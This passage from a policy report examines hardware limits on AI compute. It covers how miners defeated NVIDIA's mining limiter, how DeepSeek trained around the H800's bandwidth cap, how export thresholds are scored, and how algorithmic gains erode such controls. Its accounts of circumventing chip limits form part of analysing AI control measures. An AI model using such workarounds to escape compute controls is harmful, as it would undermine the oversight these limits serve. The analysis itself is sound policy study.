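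The limiter acted only when it detected a particular kind of work, as would the throttle that Ma and Forzani propose. Unlike their throttle, it relied on software. The driver, the program through which a computer controls its graphics card, checked for signs of the mining algorithm. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, NVIDIA said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent users from removing the limit.

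From the start, the limiter recognised only Ethereum, so the card mined other coins at full speed, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*. Then, in March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. The cards accepted it because it carried NVIDIA's genuine signature, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The driver had no expiry date, and NVIDIA could not recall the copies already in circulation. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked.

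That May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labeled them "Lite Hash Rate", as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Miners recovered the lost speed in stages.

| Date | Event | Ethereum speed compared with an unlimited card |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | About 50% |
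| March 2021 | NVIDIA releases the faulty driver | Up to 100% on some RTX 3060 systems |
| Later in 2021 | The mining program NBMiner finds a partial workaround | Up to 70% |
| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash finds a full workaround | 100% on most limited cards |
| Soon afterwards | NiceHash partly overcomes the third version of the limiter | 90% on the two newest cards |
| October 2022 | NVIDIA removes the limiter | 100% |

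The 70% figure comes from TechRadar's *Cryptominers keep hacking away at Nvidia's mining limiter*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the full workaround raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 85-88 million hashes a second to 117 million. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* covers the third version of the limiter, which NVIDIA had introduced only that year. Some miners had already found they could use a card's full power by mining Ethereum and a second coin at the same time.

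In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and claimed to have stolen the algorithm for its mining limiter. The group threatened to publish the algorithm unless NVIDIA removed the limit, according to Sims in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*. A safety limit that depended on one company's secrets would attract similar attacks.

The miners' incentive was modest compared with what a powerful AI might be worth. Smith estimated that an unthrottled RTX 3060 made around $5 a day in profit, so halving that would cost someone with 1,000 cards about $900,000 a year. This was enough to keep several groups working on the problem until they solved it.

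Even so, the limiter lasted almost as long as NVIDIA needed it. Ethereum stopped using graphics cards on 15 September 2022, about four months after the full workaround appeared. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that NVIDIA dropped the limiter from its drivers the next month. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* points out that hardly any mining was profitable by then.

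### Training DeepSeek-V3 on the H800

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as its leading H100 but had slower connections. The H800's NVLink, which joins the chips inside one machine, had a bandwidth of 400 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

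Slow connections between chips should slow training, because a leading model is too large to train on one chip. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each machine. The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, which may be in different machines. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a ratio of computing to communication of roughly one to one, so chips that took turns computing and waiting for data would have been idle about half the time.

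DeepSeek dealt with this mainly by scheduling. While a chip computed on one batch of text, it sent and received data for another. If each batch needs 10 milliseconds of computing and 10 of communication, doing one after the other takes 20 milliseconds per batch, while overlapping them takes about 10. DeepSeek also avoided a common way of splitting each layer across several chips, because it requires constant traffic over NVLink.

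The engineers then changed the model itself to suit the network. Connections between machines carried about 50 GB per second for each chip, while NVLink, which connects chips within a machine, carried 160 GB per second in practice. A token whose eight experts were in eight other machines would have needed eight slow transfers. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four machines. The network sent one copy of the token to each of these machines, and NVLink passed it on to the right chips. Sending tokens to the experts in 8 bits instead of 16 halved that traffic again.

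The training arithmetic was mostly 8-bit too, which exposed another weakness of the chip. When an H800 adds up products of 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek moved the partial total to the chip's 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

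The full training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best models of 2024.

To work around the limit, DeepSeek used up to 20 of the chip's 132 cores for communication during training, about 15% of the total. DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s, so the full effect of the slower connections is unknown, and 8-bit training would have saved money on either chip. But cutting the bandwidth by more than half did not prevent DeepSeek from training a leading model.

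DeepSeek built a model that needed less bandwidth, rather than restoring the missing bandwidth as the miners had restored their hash rate. A limit may therefore fail even if nobody can remove it, and better protection against tampering would not have helped against DeepSeek's approach.

Restricting the number of chips seems to have been more effective. Zhao and colleagues explain that their network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

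### How export rules measure a chip

The United States had already replaced one outdated measure of computing power. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had not kept up with changes in computer design and treated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specialised supercomputers. The new formula counted only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, so it would ignore nearly everything a modern AI chip does.

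The rules for AI chips changed a year after the H800's design had slipped past them. The October 2023 revision, Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the old criteria with simpler ones that no longer depended on connection speed, so the H800 needed a licence too. The main criterion is a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

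A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. NVIDIA's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second in 16 bits, and multiplying 2,250 by 16 gives a score of 36,000. In 4 bits it performs four times as many operations, so the score is the same. Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its score is 4,800 or more, and chips with high performance for their area need one at lower scores.

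Multiplying by the number of bits assumes that a 4-bit operation is worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. That was reasonable when developers trained models in 16 bits. A chip just under the 4,800 threshold can do nearly 300 trillion operations a second in 16 bits or 1,200 trillion in 4. Once a developer learns to train mostly in 4 bits, as NVIDIA has, the same chip can do up to four times as much useful work. Progress in low-precision training therefore weakens the limit even if the chip and the law stay the same.

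The score also leaves out memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast a model generates text. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China after the 2023 rule, has less than a sixth of the H100's score but faster memory. For a single user of the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, the H20's memory allows about 29 tokens a second and the H100's about 24.

### The rules in late 2026

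The United States has since added memory bandwidth to its tests. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews exports of some chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. A chip qualifies if its score is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says these limits roughly match NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table uses the manufacturers' figures.

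| Chip | Approximate score (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Chips below the limits aren't guaranteed an export licence. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and that BIS still refuses by default to license shipments of the same chips from other countries.

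Another rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers remote access, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country without importing any. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the restrictions on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers.

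The licence threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster of H800s had about 32 million TPP, so renting the equivalent today would require a licence. But 760 chips as fast as the H800 could do the 2.788 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months, so the rule would have slowed the training without preventing it.

The November rule treats memory differently from the January rule. The remote-access control leaves out the export category for high-bandwidth memory sold separately, and the 12 million threshold counts only processing performance. A data centre could therefore stay below the threshold and still run models very well.

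The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had already stopped enforcing. The rescinded parts included an export category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so current US hardware limits have no matching export category for the models themselves.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. A model that took six months to train on a given cluster would take one month a year later. If a hardware limit cuts effective resources by a factor of k, better algorithms make up for it after

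log k / log 6 years.

| Cut in effective resources | Time until better algorithms make up for it |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months |
| 5 times | 11 months |
| 8 times | 14 months |
| 100 times | 31 months |

This calculation is rough, especially for a throttle, because the sixfold rate applies to the computing needed to train a model, while a throttle slows the model's use. Training a model with less computing doesn't make a chip produce tokens faster. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing needed to use a model, since a better-trained small model may match a larger one and a more capable model may need fewer tokens, but the rate could be higher or lower than sixfold. The trend also may not continue.

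Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a similar account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The rescinded export category would therefore have excluded most of those models.

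Kaplan's figure can also be used to test the November rule. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 760 H200s, working at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, would need nearly 13 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, 30 times as many. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the cluster could reach the same ability in about two years using algorithms from one year later, and in about four months using those from two years later. The threshold is a serious obstacle to training today's best models, but it would have to be lowered quickly to remain a serious obstacle.

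### What people can run for themselves

A limit on the leading companies' chips also becomes less effective when similar models are available to download, since anyone can run those on unrestricted hardware. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

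Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs more than 40 times the 32 GB of memory on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. But smaller models are catching up. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models a single gaming card could run were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The 8-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B from the hacking test described earlier takes up 27 GB, so it fits on an RTX 5090.

Mixture-of-experts models can also run partly from ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than a graphics card's. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so the complete model can run on modest hardware. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a consumer graphics card. That is twice as fast as the throttled chip in the earlier example.

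### What a temporary limit is worth

Defenders of hardware limits can reply that a temporary limit is still useful. Eleven months is long enough to repair many software flaws or to develop a better safeguard. The mining limiter was needed only until Ethereum stopped using mining. An AI limit has no such end date, so the case for it depends on people using the delay for such work.

A limit can also keep a developer behind its competitors after better algorithms have let it reach the abilities the limit once prevented. If those algorithms are available to everyone, a developer with a fifth of its competitors' effective computing reaches each level of ability about eleven months after they do. This lag continues to matter in a race with defenders to find software flaws, but it only postpones the day when the developer's AI can design a particular weapon. Restricting computing probably also slows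 the discovery of better algorithms, because computing is, according to Kaplan, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Regulators can tighten a limit as algorithms improve, though keeping up would be hard. To offset a sixfold yearly improvement, the licence threshold of 4,800 set in October 2023 would have had to fall to 800 after one year, 133 after two and 22 after three. A phone chip that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 280, so the rule would have covered phones after two years. In practice, BIS loosened its policy in January 2026 and tightened it in November. Tightening a rule also does not affect chips already sold. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s after the United States had restricted their sale.

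### Building the limit into silicon

Another reply is that the mining limiter was a poor example because it relied on drivers and firmware, and one mistaken signature defeated part of it. An attacker can't download a new version of a fixed circuit, and altering one requires expensive equipment and separate work on each chip. The H800's slower connections are evidence for this view, since DeepSeek had strong reasons to restore them but redesigned its model instead.

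Companies may still prefer software because it is cheaper and easier to change. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* describes a gaming card for China. The card's driver or firmware reportedly slows it after three seconds when it detects certain AI work or mining. The article relies on one forum user's tests, which also suggested that generative AI was unaffected. If so, this limiter shares the earlier one's weakness of acting only on work it recognises.

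Nobody can correct or tighten a fixed circuit after manufacture. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposal for limits that resist tampering but can still be updated. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, check what the chip was doing and block anything that broke the current rules. Authorised parties could update those rules. The updates would need strong protection, since a stolen signing key or a mistaken approval could undo the limit on every chip at once.

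This technology isn't ready, which fits Ansari's view of hardware enforcement in general. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite an estimate by the technology's proponents that it might take "several years" to develop. They also doubt that it could reliably keep a powerful AI from having particular dangerous abilities, because such abilities may come with general competence. An AI without obvious weapons skills could still do research that someone else turns into a weapon.

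The delay matters because better algorithms will keep increasing what unrestricted chips can do. If FlexHEGs took three years to develop and algorithms became six times as efficient each year, chips sold today without them could by then do training that would need 216 times as much computing now. Replacing the old chips would add to the delay.

### Who would have to adopt it

A built-in control would need the cooperation of the companies that design AI chips, including NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. NVIDIA voluntarily adopted the mining limiter to protect its gaming business, and it dropped the limiter when that reason disappeared. It has no similar reason to slow its AI customers. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against putting kill switches in chips, partly because hackers could exploit them.

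Governments would therefore probably have to require the controls, and one government would not be enough. If only American designers had to comply, buyers could turn to Chinese chips such as Huawei's. Patell and Guest add that countries checking each other's compliance would have to inspect known data centres and also rule out secret ones, which could require intrusive tracking of chips.

Export licences are the most readily available tool for the United States. Under the January 2026 rule, chips bound for China already pass through an American laboratory, where testers could also check for a built-in control. But these checks would cover only exported chips, and many of the most capable AI systems run in the United States. Limiting those systems would require a domestic law or an agreement among the companies that run them.
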